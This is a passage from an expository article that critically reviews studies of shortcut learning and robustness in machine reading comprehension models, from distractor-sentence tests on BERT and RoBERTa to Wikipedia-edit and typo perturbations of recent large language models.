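The program that chose the extracted options checked that they shared few words with the correct answer, but not that they differed from it in meaning. In one item, a boy comes home crying "with 'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test", and the recorded answer to why he arrived home in tears is "he failed in the Chinese exam". Si and colleagues list a model's choice of "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test" as an error, but it is at least as good an answer. In another item, the option "find other people online" counts as wrong, although the passage says that patients with rare diseases use social networking to do this.

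The human check suggests that such cases are too rare to explain the drop. Annotators could mark an item as unanswerable, for example because it had several correct options, and they did so for one of the 50 items with extracted options. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, but even that would leave most of ALBERT's 34-point drop unexplained.

The human percentages appear to leave out items the annotators marked as unanswerable. They match 44 correct answers out of 49 for the added sentences and 47 out of 49 for the extracted options. A single answer changes each score by two points, so the differences between the four sets mean little. Si and colleagues examined the mistakes and attributed them to ordinary misreading, not to the changes. But the same annotators made no mistakes on the original sample, so the added sentences may have made the task slightly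 harder for people too.

AdvRACE excludes two other kinds of change. When a program paraphrased the passages, annotators marked 15 of 50 items as unanswerable, 13 of them because key information was missing. Word replacements chosen to make RoBERTa answer incorrectly lowered its score by 13 points but the other models' scores by only 4 to 6.

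## Why the models learn shortcuts, and what retraining repairs

RoBERTa lost 35 points on RACE when a program replaced the wrong options with phrases copied from the passage. A failure like this could have any of three causes. The dataset may have so many questions with shortcuts that a model can do well using only those. Fine-tuning may teach the model the easiest rule first and nothing further, even if some of the questions require more. Or pretraining may not have given the model the ability it needs to answer the question. The remedy depends on the cause, since better questions won't help much if the pretrained encoder lacks that ability.

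### Taking away the question or the passage

One simple way to check a dataset is to remove the question or the passage and see how well a model still scores. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) did this just before BERT came out. On the children's-book test, where a model fills a gap in a sentence from ten candidates, one model picked the missing verb 55.7% of the time without the story and 52.5% with it. SQuAD 1.1 was much harder to answer without the real question or passage. The model QANet scored 79.1% F1 normally, 14.8% when each passage came with a random question, and 4.0% when the passage was random words with possible answers scattered among them.

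BERT needs the question to do well on SQuAD 1.1. Sugawara and colleagues found that the larger BERT scored 91.5% F1 with the questions and 12.0% without them. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 50.1% without the questions, but only because it always abstained, which is correct for the roughly half of questions that have no answer. This also explains why Sen and Saffari's smaller BERT did better on SQuAD 2.0 without the question (49.5%) than with only its first half (36.4%) or first word (22.8%).

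These tests rule out only shortcuts that ignore the question or the passage completely. Sen and Saffari also wrote a program that uses only the first word of the question, returning the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. It scored 35.9% F1 on Natural Questions, about half of BERT's 73.5%. It scored 30.0% on SQuAD 2.0, but a program that always abstains does better than that.

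### How much of the passage matters

Sugawara and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from the test items. The table shows some of their results for the larger BERT, fine-tuned on ordinary text. The scores are F1 for the first two datasets and accuracy for RACE.

| What remains | SQuAD 1.1 | HotpotQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 91.5% | 63.6% | 68.8% |
| Only the question word of the question | 15.2% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
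| Only function words in the passage | 17.4% | 7.8% | 43.2% |
| Only content words in the passage | 80.7% | 56.2% | 62.0% |
| Only the sentence most like the question | 68.5% | 16.9% | 52.1% |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3% | 53.7% | 66.8% |
| No "not", "every", "if" and similar words | 91.0% | 62.1% | 67.7% |

On SQuAD 1.1, BERT keeps three quarters of its score when the passage is cut to the sentence that shares the most words with the question. A model that learned to look there first would do well on this dataset. On HotpotQA, where questions draw on several paragraphs, BERT loses most of its score after the same cut.

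The last row helps explain why models handle negation badly. Deleting words such as "not" lowers the SQuAD 1.1 score by half a point, so a model that ignores them does almost as well in training and on the ordinary test.

A high score on altered text doesn't always mean that a model has learned a shortcut. Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of each passage, and BERT's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell only from 75.6% to 70.5%. They conclude that for many questions a model doesn't need to understand how a paragraph is organised. But a person wouldn't need to either, since earlier work cited by Sugawara and colleagues found that a single sentence is enough to answer more than 90% of SQuAD 1.1 questions. The small drop therefore reflects a limit of the test, not a fault in BERT. F1 fell further on TriviaQA (from 58.7% to 38.7%) and NewsQA (from 60.1% to 48.2%). Passages in these two datasets are too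 long to fit in one BERT window, so shuffling also changes which sentences BERT can process together.

Low scores should also be interpreted with care, because altered text is unfamiliar to the model. BERT scored 35.9% on SQuAD 1.1 when all the words in the passages were scrambled, and 68.0% after fine-tuning on scrambled passages, so more than half of the original loss came from unfamiliarity. On SQuAD 2.0, the same training raised the score to 80.6%, only 1.3 points below normal, which seems too high for scrambled text. The program had scrambled the passages in blocks as long as the answer, but an unanswerable question has no answer to set the block length. The model may have learned to use the blocks to tell passages that contain an answer from those that don't.

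Sugawara and colleagues also tested whether people could answer the altered questions. They took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly, scrambled all the words in the passages, and judged a question solvable if the text still gave a reasonable basis for the answer. Only 6 of the 20 were solvable, yet BERT got 15 right. When asked what we can learn about a teacher named Chris Ulmer, BERT still chose "He praises his students one by one", though the researchers considered the scrambled passage useless to a human reader. The comparison favours BERT because it had already answered all 20 questions correctly and could also be right by luck. But guessing alone would give about 5 correct answers, so the options or the scrambled words must have contained cues that people missed.

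### Random answers and shared words

In another experiment, Sen and Saffari corrupted only the training data, not the test data. They replaced the answers to 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings of the same length from the same passage. The scores are F1 on answerable questions.

| Dataset | No random answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5% | 77.1% | 73.9% | 32.1% |
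| Natural Questions | 70.6% | 68.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| NewsQA | 56.3% | 50.8% | 30.2% | 2.0% |
| TriviaQA | 46.8% | 36.6% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| QuAC | 20.3% | 16.4% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

Sen and Saffari call SQuAD and Natural Questions "suspiciously robust". They doubt that random strings teach a model anything, so they infer that some test questions are trivial.

I don't think this follows. The other 10% of the answers were correct, which leaves about 8,700 good examples in SQuAD 2.0. The random answers are also scattered across the passage. In a 120-word passage, the correct starting word is the target 10% of the time, while each wrong word is the target less than 1% of the time. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so an ideal learner would still rank the correct answer first. A score of 32.1% could therefore mean that BERT learned something from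 the correct answers. The 0.0% on TriviaQA probably means that the model always abstained, since even random spans would sometimes overlap with an answer.

Their evidence on word overlap is better. They ran each of their five fine-tuned BERT models on every test set and computed, for each question, the share of its words that also occur in the passage. When this share was high, more of the models answered answerable questions correctly, but fewer recognised that an unanswerable question had no answer. This pattern fits a model that treats shared words as a sign that the answer is present. If high overlap only made the text easier to read, it should have helped with both kinds of question. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and unanswerable questions with high overlap may be harder for anyone because they imitate answerable ones more closely.

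The models also did worse on every dataset other than their own. For example, the SQuAD model scored 48.7% on Natural Questions, while the model trained on that dataset scored 73.5%.

### The easiest rule comes first

A model trained on a dataset with many shortcuts can still learn not to rely on them, because the training data also includes harder questions. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied what happens during fine-tuning in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* Existing datasets don't mark which questions have a shortcut, so the researchers built two datasets from SQuAD with two versions of each item.

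The first dataset tests whether a model can find the answer just by looking for the right type of answer, such as a date. One question is "When did Luther graduate?" In the challenging version, the passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so the model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". In the shortcut version, a program has deleted the sentence containing 1501, so any model that looks for a date will find 1506.

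The second dataset tests word matching. The researchers reworded the sentence containing the answer by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. The challenging passage has only the reworded sentence. The shortcut passage also keeps the original sentence, which shares at least three quarters of its content words with the question.

Lai and colleagues then varied the share of shortcut questions in the training data from 0% to 90%. As the share rose, BiDAF, the older model without pretraining, fell from 69% to 55% F1 on the challenging questions in the first dataset. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same trend. Scores on the shortcut questions hardly changed.

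They conclude that shortcut questions hinder models from learning to recognise paraphrases. At least part of the drop may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model had a tenth as many challenging questions to learn from. The training set has 6,306 items, so when 90% of them are shortcut versions, only about 630 challenging ones are left. Training a model on those 630 questions alone would separate the two explanations.

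The evidence on the order of learning is stronger. BERT needed 250 training steps to reach 90% F1 on the shortcut versions of the first dataset, and 350 on the challenging versions. When training mixed both kinds, scores on the shortcut versions rose first, even when only 10% of the training questions had a shortcut. In one example from a mixed set, BERT could answer the shortcut version of a question after 380 steps and the challenging version only after 630.

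A model might then stop improving because a question adds almost nothing to the loss once the model gives the right answer a probability close to 1. If a shortcut answers 90% of the questions, further training changes the model mainly to fit the remaining 10%. With 90% shortcut questions, the gap between BiDAF's scores on the two versions stayed wide. With 10% shortcut questions, the gap peaked at 27 points and then shrank to 24 as the model improved on the challenging questions.

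Lai and colleagues also tested how many of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vectors the output layer needs. To reach 91% F1, it needed 96 for the shortcut versions and 384 for the challenging ones. They take this as a sign that shortcuts require fewer parameters. But they switched off numbers only in the last layer, so the test shows how compactly BERT can pass the answer to the output layer, not how large a network must be to find it.

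### When every answer is in the first sentence

Sometimes the training data give a model no way to tell a shortcut from the intended task. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) created an extreme case by fine-tuning models only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions with an answer in the first sentence of the passage. On the normal development set, F1 fell to 37.5% for BERT, 45.3% for XLNet and 27.9% for BiDAF. BERT scored 85.1% when trained on a random sample of the same size, so the smaller amount of data did not cause its drop.

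BERT had learned to look for answers in the first sentence. It scored 85.8% when the answer was there and 12.1% when it was elsewhere. This is hardly a failure of fine-tuning, because "find the answer" and "find the answer in the first sentence" fit the training data equally well. BERT trained on the same passages with their sentences shuffled scored 81.9%.

They also found a way to remove the bias without changing the text. During training, they multiplied the model's probability for each token by a bonus if the token was in the first sentence:

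p̂ᵢ = pᵢ × exp(g × bᵢ) / Z,

where pᵢ is the model's own probability for token i, bᵢ is 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere, and Z makes the results sum to 1. The loss uses p̂ᵢ, but at test time the model uses pᵢ alone. The bonus already takes care of the position, so the network gains little by learning it and has to learn what else marks the answer.

| Training of BERT | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All |
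|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 85.8% | 12.1% | 37.5% |
| With a fixed bonus (g = 1) | 87.1% | 18.7% | 42.2% |
| With a learned bonus | 85.2% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| All of SQuAD 1.1 | 88.7% | 88.6% | 88.6% |

The fixed bonus barely helped because it was too small. With g = 1, it multiplies a token's probability by only 2.7. When the model learned g, the average was 7.42, which multiplies the probability by about 1,700, so the network could rely entirely on the bonus for the position.

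This is good evidence that a shortcut can hide an ability that the same training data can teach. It is less useful as a general remedy, because Ko and colleagues knew in advance which shortcut to correct for. The last row of the table shows that ordinary SQuAD doesn't cause this bias, even though about a third of its answers are in the first sentence.

### What pretraining contributes

The evidence for the third source is thinner. Pretraining doesn't prevent shortcuts, since BERT and XLNet both learned to use only the first sentence, but it does affect how badly a model fails. In the AdvRACE tests by Si and colleagues, added sentences lowered BERT's score by twice as many points as RoBERTa's, and most of this difference probably comes from pretraining. The comparison can't show which of RoBERTa's several changes to pretraining helped.

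Looking inside the network might show where the reading goes wrong. Albilali, Al-Twairesh and Hosny (2021), in *What does BERT learn from Arabic machine reading comprehension datasets?*, studied AraBERT, which has the same design as the smaller BERT but was pretrained on Arabic text. They added scrambled words to the passages of four span-extraction datasets. The most harmful version mixed the question's words with those of a random passage sentence that didn't contain the answer.

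They report that this cut F1 by about 45% on two datasets, XQuAD and MLQA, and by 23% on a third, TyDi QA. The three losses are almost the same in points (18.7, 18.0 and 18.8), but the percentages differ because AraBERT started at about 40% on the first two datasets and 82% on the third. In another version, the scrambled text contained the question and the correct answer, and F1 on MLQA rose from 39.6% to 43.7%. Answers taken from the scrambled text earn F1 credit, which hides some of the errors.

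Albilali and colleagues then reduced the 768-number vectors of a few examples from several layers to two dimensions to plot them. In an example that AraBERT answered correctly, words on similar topics were close together in layer 2, related names were close together in layer 5, and the question was close to the relevant sentence in layer 7. By layer 11, the answer was separate from everything else. In an example that AraBERT answered incorrectly, the question asked when the footballer Kevin De Bruyne joined Manchester City. AraBERT chose 2012 from the scrambled text instead of the correct answer, 2015. In layer 7, the question's words were close to the scrambled words and far from the relevant sentence.

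The researchers suggest that finding the relevant sentence in the middle layers is important for a correct answer, but their plots cast some doubt on this. Without the scrambled text, the question's words were also far from the relevant sentence in layer 7, yet AraBERT still answered 2015. The scrambled text also repeats words from the question, and the same words tend to have similar vectors whether or not the scrambled text affects the model's answer. The plots are useful for forming a hypothesis, but they cover too few examples to test it.

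### Retraining on added sentences

Retraining is a better test of the cause. If a model fails only because relying on a shortcut never hurt its performance in training, then training it on altered items should fix the failure, and the fix should still work when the alteration changes slightly.

Jia and Liang tried this in 2017 with BiDAF. They added a distractor sentence, without human corrections, to a copy of each training passage and trained the model on the original and altered passages together. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, and it lost less than a point on ordinary SQuAD. They then changed the attack by moving the distractor to the start of the passage and using different fake answers (such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean"). On this version the retrained model scored 39.2%, compared with 34.3% for the original model. It had mostly learned to ignore the last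 sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

Si and colleagues found the same problem with a pretrained encoder. They applied each AdvRACE alteration to a random quarter of the RACE training data, added the altered items to the ordinary ones, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the combined set. Each column below is a different training set, and the scores are accuracy.

| Test set | Ordinary | With added sentences | With swapped letters | With extracted options | With generated options | With all four |
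|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 82.1% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Added sentences | 62.3% | 88.0% | 57.8% | 76.2% | 65.6% | 88.0% |
| Swapped letters | 69.4% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 66.4% | 67.2% | 75.4% |
| Extracted options | 48.8% | 47.0% | 44.9% | 89.4% | 60.3% | 89.9% |
| Generated options | 68.9% | 66.6% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

The retrained models in the last column score higher on three of the altered tests than on the original one. This is suspicious because the alterations were meant to make the items harder, so the high scores may not mean that retraining solves the problem.

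Si and colleagues tested what the retrained models had learned by inserting a sentence that joined the question to the correct option. This should make an item easier, and the ordinary RoBERTa scored 95.8%. The model trained on added sentences scored 19.7%, and the one trained on all four alterations scored 11.3%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. In training, the option in the inserted sentence had always been wrong, so these models had learned to reject it.

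The new options had a different weakness. A model could often pick the correct option by recognising human writing, because people had written that option and a program had supplied the other three. RoBERTa, trained and tested on the options alone, scored 73.8% with extracted options and 83.7% with generated ones, compared with 39.8% on ordinary RACE.

In the table, training on extracted options also raised accuracy on added sentences, from 62.3% to 76.2%. Si and colleagues suggest that the model had come to rely less on matching text, which would be a more general improvement. But it may instead have learned to reject any option that appears word for word in the passage. This rule works on both tests, because the added sentences also contain wrong options word for word.

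The gain on swapped letters is smaller but easier to believe, because a swap doesn't reveal which option is correct. Training on misspelt words raised accuracy from 69.4% to 74.1%, recovering a third of what was lost to the swaps, but it lowered the scores on all the other tests.

A retrained model can master the alteration it was trained on, so researchers need tests that it hasn't been trained for. In *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) raised two main concerns. Public test sets of this kind were lacking, and reading comprehension researchers had not adopted some remedies used elsewhere.

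### Letting the model find its own weak points

If fixed rules leave patterns for a model to exploit, one option is to generate the misleading text from the model itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, did this in four steps:

1. They insert ten new vectors at a random point between two sentences of a training passage. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the vectors of about 200 words, most of them related to the question or passage.
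2. They keep the model fixed and adjust the weights so that the model moves its answer into the inserted stretch and gives the real answer a lower probability.
3. They replace each mixture with the word that has the largest weight, which gives ten real words.
4. They add the altered passages to the training data, retrain the model, and start again, for up to five rounds.

The table shows F1 for the smaller BERT. For comparison, the last column shows F1 after training on AddSentDiverse, a 2018 dataset with about 22,000 extra items built by rules much like AddSent's.

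| Test set | Ordinary training | With searched text | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.4% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| AddSent | 49.9% | 57.2% | 80.4% |
| AddAny | 47.8% | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| AddAny with more kinds of words | 52.8% | 70.7% | 61.2% |
| Answer sentence repeated without the answer | 74.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Negated sentence with a fake answer | 69.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |

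Liu and colleagues describe their method as more general than training on sentences written by rules. It improved the smaller BERT on all five altered tests, and because the added text may appear anywhere, a model can't benefit from skipping the last sentence. But the largest gains were on AddAny and its extension, which use gibberish, and the method's search also produces gibberish, such as "something on not absent theory absent nor idea". On AddSent, which uses grammatical sentences, the smaller BERT gained 7 points and the larger gained 3.

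The last two tests give the fairest comparison because they resemble neither kind of training text. Averaged over these tests and all four models, training on the searched text raised F1 by about 1.5 points, while training on AddSentDiverse raised it by 0.3. Training on the searched text therefore generalizes somewhat better, but most of its benefit is on similar text.

### Changing the word vectors

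Another approach never turns the changes back into words, so it leaves no telltale sentences or options in the training data. The training adds a small change δ to the token vectors that enter the network. With x for these vectors, y for the correct answer and θ for the model's parameters, the aim is

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner part selects the change within the size limit ε that raises the loss L the most. The outer part adjusts the model to answer correctly despite that change. Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so in practice training approximates it by taking a few steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

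Adversarial training normally gives each occurrence of a word its own change. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021) thought that this ignores what the occurrences have in common, and proposed PQAT in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*. In PQAT, all occurrences of "rock" in the passage share one change, and all those in the question share another. The table gives F1 for the smaller RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD 1.1 without distractor sentences.

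| Training | SQuAD 1.1 | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 68.8% | 59.7% |
| Separate changes | 92.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| PQAT | 92.3% | 73.6% | 64.7% |

PQAT gained about 5 points on both distractor tests, far less than Jia and Liang's retrained model gained on AddSent. The smaller gain is more convincing, because PQAT was never trained on distractors and couldn't have learned where they appear or which fake answers they contain. The gap between its scores on the ordinary test and AddOneSent shrank from 22.7 points to 18.7, so more than four fifths of the gap remained.

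PQAT also raised the smaller RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 83.2% to 84.8%, which suggests that the training didn't make the model miss small changes that matter. Accuracy on RACE rose from 74.8% to 76.3%. Yang and colleagues didn't run the models on altered questions that call for a different answer, which would have been a more direct check.

### Questions written against a model

People can also look for a model's weak points. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had people write reading comprehension questions while a model tried to answer them, so the writers could aim for questions it got wrong. Such questions can vary far more than those generated by fixed rules, but they are expensive to collect.

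*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a cheaper way to get more training questions like those people write to fool a model. Starting from a smaller set of such human-written questions, the researchers built a program that selects passages, picks possible answers, writes questions, and then filters out or relabels the poor ones. Adding these questions to the training data raised the best F1 on AdversarialQA, a test set of questions written to fool models, by 3.7 points. It also improved results on nine of twelve other question-answering datasets.

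The researchers then asked crowdworkers to write new questions to fool the finished models. The crowdworkers succeeded 17.6% of the time against a model trained without the program's questions and 8.8% of the time against one trained with them. This test is harder than a fixed set of altered items because a person who notices that a model always rejects a certain kind of sentence can exploit that. The exact rates depend on the crowdworkers' skill and persistence, but the comparison between the two models depends on them much less.

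## Ordinary Wikipedia edits and the errors of later models

Programs or people produced most of the altered passages in these experiments by changing the text in a particular way, often to make a model fail. Wikipedia's editors change the same kind of passage every day for reasons unrelated to language models, so their edits are closer to what a question-answering system would process in use. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, found that such edits hardly changed the scores of the 16 encoders they tested.

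### One revision later

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles. For each article in the SQuAD development set, a program compared every version with the next and collected the paragraphs that editors had changed. When the older version of a paragraph matched a SQuAD passage, the program replaced the passage with the newer version. The questions and recorded answers stayed the same.

The program kept a question only if all its recorded answers still appeared in the new passage. For unanswerable questions, the plausible wrong answers had to appear there instead. This filter removes most edits that change the fact a question asks about, so the experiment mainly tests for oversensitivity. Each new passage also differs from the old one by only one edit, and ten years of editing could have a larger effect.

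The encoders lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their original F1 on SQuAD 1.1, and between 0.4% and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The largest loss in any category was 3.06%, for a version of ALBERT on answerable questions. All 16 encoders lost a little on answerable questions, while 10 gained a little on unanswerable ones. We would expect this if the edits made the models abstain slightly more often.

Models seem much more fragile under artificial perturbations than under Wikipedia edits. Adding one randomly chosen distractor sentence lowered the larger BERT's exact-match score by 22%. The Wikipedia results are closer to those for typing errors, which also weren't designed to fool a model. When people retyped the questions without seeing the screen, BERT's F1 fell by about 3%.

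On SQuAD 2.0, Wu and colleagues found 384 questions that at least one encoder answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. But if each of the 16 encoders independently failed on just 1% of the questions, at least one would fail on about 15% of them.

### Which edits cause errors

Wu and colleagues sorted the edits by purpose, such as copy editing, adding content, updating facts and vandalism. They compared 210 edited passages on which an encoder had failed with 210 on which every encoder had answered correctly both times. The mix of edits was much the same in both groups. Copy editing was involved in more than 40% of the failures, but it was also common among the successes. Edit size in bytes had almost no correlation with failure.

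The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the editor had changed the sentence containing the answer in 65.5% of the failures, compared with 28.5% of the successes. This agrees with the twin-sentence attack on BERT, in which substituting synonyms in the answer sentence alone lowered F1 by 20 points. In the remaining third of the failures, the answer sentence was unchanged, so the cause must be elsewhere in the passage.

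Some edits corrected a model's error by accident. One SQuAD 2.0 question asks for a fourth source of tumour antigens, but the passage gives only three. BERT wrongly answered with the third. After an editor expanded a list of cancers caused by a virus, which is irrelevant to the question, BERT correctly abstained.

To check that the failures were real, two people answered the questions from the 210 edited passages on which an encoder had failed, and a third settled disagreements. They found the recorded answer in 86% of cases. In the other 14%, the edit may have made the recorded answer wrong or hard to find, or the question may have been faulty from the start. The researchers could have separated these two causes by having people answer the same questions from the original passages, but they did not.

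### Do later models inherit the errors?

Wu and colleagues then tested generative models, which write an answer instead of marking one in the passage, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's instruction-trained Flan-T5 family. On the full sets of edited passages, most of these models' scores fell about as little as the encoders' did. Flan-T5's scores fell by between 0.6% and 1.4%, and the scores of two other models rose slightly. The exception was the smaller Falcon model, whose score fell by 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

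The larger drops occur on two "challenge sets" that the researchers built from the encoders' failures. The first has 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1, and the second has 442 from SQuAD 2.0. The table gives F1 for the encoders and Flan-T5. For the other models, it gives the share of responses that contain a recorded answer or, for unanswerable questions, a phrase such as "unanswerable".

| Model | First set, original → edited | Second set, original → edited |
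|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 83.7% → 70.2% | 68.4% → 55.0% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 90.2% → 79.5% | 84.3% → 68.5% |
| Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) | 91.6% → 81.5% | 85.8% → 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 87.6% → 73.9% | 61.3% → 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 92.3% → 81.6% | 80.5% → 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% → 85.9% | 80.1% → 75.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the later models "inherit these errors". How much this means depends on the way they selected the questions.

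For each pair of passage versions, a program counted the encoder failures in both directions. It labelled the versions "original" and "edited" in whichever order gave more failures, then dropped every question on which no encoder had failed. Finally, it kept only pairs in which the "original" was the SQuAD passage. Suppose five encoders fail only on the new version of a passage and two fail only on the old one. In the full set, these differences partly cancel out. The challenge set favours failures on the new version, because it includes this pair but would leave it out if the numbers were reversed.

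The encoders' scores on these sets therefore had to fall. The generative models played no part in the selection, so their losses are evidence that a passage version that is harder for encoders also tends to be harder for GPT-4o. But this doesn't show that the later models inherited the encoders' errors, since two people can misread the same badly worded sentence independently. A fairer test would also include the questions on which the edit had helped the encoders. If the generative models improved on those by a similar amount, the edits would be making the text easier in some cases and harder in others, as the small losses on the full sets suggest.

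Invalid questions could also explain many of the errors. GPT-4o went from 218 correct answers to 201 on the first set, a net loss of 17. If 14% of the questions were invalid, as in the human check, about 33 would be invalid, nearly twice the net loss. The human check covered a different selection of SQuAD 2.0 questions, so the true share could be higher or lower. Choosing the order that produces more failures may well raise the share, since a version that obscures the answer will cause many failures.

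Some errors, however, are real failures of reading. One question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO is also an alumnus of the University of Chicago, and the answer is Jon Corzine. In the edited passage, the list of alumni is longer and includes Jon Winkelreid, the CEO of TPG Group and a former COO of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3 model switched from Corzine to Winkelreid, even though the passage still names Corzine as Goldman's CEO. The new text works like a distractor sentence, but it came from an ordinary edit.

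The scoring adds further uncertainty. It would count a response naming both Corzine and Winkelreid as correct, so it can hide some confusion. It can also exaggerate a drop, because a correct answer in different words gets no credit, and an edit may change how a model phrases its answer. The drops for GPT-4o and BERT are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same questions.

### Harder questions

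Wu and colleagues also applied single Wikipedia edits to seven other datasets, this time without selecting questions that encoders had failed. The table shows the average drop in score for 13 generative models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, as a share of their original scores.

| Dataset | Average loss |
|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 3.9% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several paragraphs) | 4.7% |
| TyDi QA (questions written without seeing the answer) | 8.6% |
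| AdversarialQA (three sets written to fool a model) | 11.0% to 12.7% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 22.2% |

These losses are much larger than those on the full SQuAD sets, and choosing examples that encoder models failed on can't explain them. Part of the reason may be that people wrote each question for the original passage. An edit can easily weaken the match between question and passage but will seldom improve it, and a weaker match is more likely to cause an error when the question is hard.

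The DROP result needs the most caution because many of its answers are numbers that a reader has to calculate. If an editor corrects a figure in a passage, the right answer may change while the old answer still appears somewhere in the text, perhaps as part of a date or another score. The filter would then keep the question. Wu and colleagues had people check validity only for SQuAD, so it is unclear how often this happens.

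### Retraining on real edits

Wu and colleagues tested whether encoders could learn to handle edits. They collected about 5,300 edited passages from the articles in the SQuAD training set, added them to the ordinary training data, and fine-tuned six encoders again. The table shows F1 on the first challenge set before and after this retraining. DeBERTa is a later encoder from Microsoft.

| Model | Original passages | Edited passages |
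|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5% → 63.4% | 47.6% → 51.9% |
| BERT (large) | 83.7% → 80.1% | 70.2% → 67.5% |
| SpanBERT (large) | 88.2% → 86.6% | 74.8% → 76.1% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 90.2% → 87.2% | 79.5% → 76.5% |
| ALBERT (largest) | 89.6% → 90.9% | 78.8% → 81.1% |
| DeBERTa (large) | 92.5% → 91.8% | 78.5% → 81.5% |

The researchers report that retraining generally improves robustness, which they measure by the relative drop from original to edited passages. But this drop can shrink because a model gets worse on the original passages. DistilBERT's gap fell from 23 points to 12, mostly for this reason. BERT and RoBERTa did worse on both kinds of passage after retraining. Results were better with the second challenge set, where all six encoders gained 1.5 to 4.5 points on the edited passages.

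Even these gains may come partly from how the questions were selected. The challenge sets contain questions that the first round of fine-tuned encoders got right on the original passage and wrong on the edited one. Some of those results were luck, so a fresh copy of the same encoder would probably do a little worse on the originals and a little better on the edited passages, whatever its training data. Fine-tuning the encoders again on ordinary SQuAD would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

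Artificial noise in the training data also helped, in some cases more than real edits did. The models may therefore have gained from more varied text in general, rather than from learning what Wikipedia edits look like.

### Newer models under perturbation

GPT-4o was released in 2024, and much stronger models have come out since. Few recent studies repeat the SQuAD experiments on them, but several make similar changes to other tests.

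Typos still lower scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped one letter in 10% of the words in four tests, of which only BoolQ has questions about a passage. The BoolQ score of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, fell from 87.8% to 80.3%. Fillers such as "um" barely changed its score (87.0%), whereas a single "really" or "actually" had lowered BERT's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by about 6 points.

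Swapping neighbouring letters did more damage on an arithmetic test, where the same model's score fell from 84.5% to 56.9%, than on BoolQ, where it still scored 81.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Other words in a passage often help a reader recover a misspelt one, but the rest of an arithmetic problem may give no clue to a garbled number.

Reasoning before answering did not help OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Averaged over the four tests, wrong keys lowered its score from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it.

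*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, on six multiple-choice tests. For each type of change, it used the variant that lowered a model's score most. Word-level noise, such as typos and split words, lowered scores by 6.5 points for Opus, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 9.4 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Paraphrases lowered Opus's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and most of the questions test knowledge rather than reading, so these figures don't translate directly into losses on SQuAD or RACE.

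Adding wrong options also lowers scores, partly because guessing becomes harder. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 95.5% on medical exam questions with one wrong option and 90.5% with four, where random guessing would score 50% and 20%. Its gain over guessing fell only from 91% to 88% of the largest possible gain, so the extra options did little harm. The same measure fell further on a harder set of medical cases, from 80% with one wrong option to 71% with three.

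Some changes to the input also change the correct answer. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that typos caused moderate drops in performance, while replacing the correct option with "None of these" caused large ones. To answer correctly after that replacement, a model has to reject all the other options rather than choose the most plausible one. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tests both kinds of change on an AI agent that searches for evidence. The agent succeeded on 92% of paraphrases. In one example, it stopped giving a company founder's birthplace after the researchers deleted the passage that stated it. But when told that not all six sensors had passed a test, it concluded that some had, which doesn't follow.

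### Shared shortcuts and remembered answers

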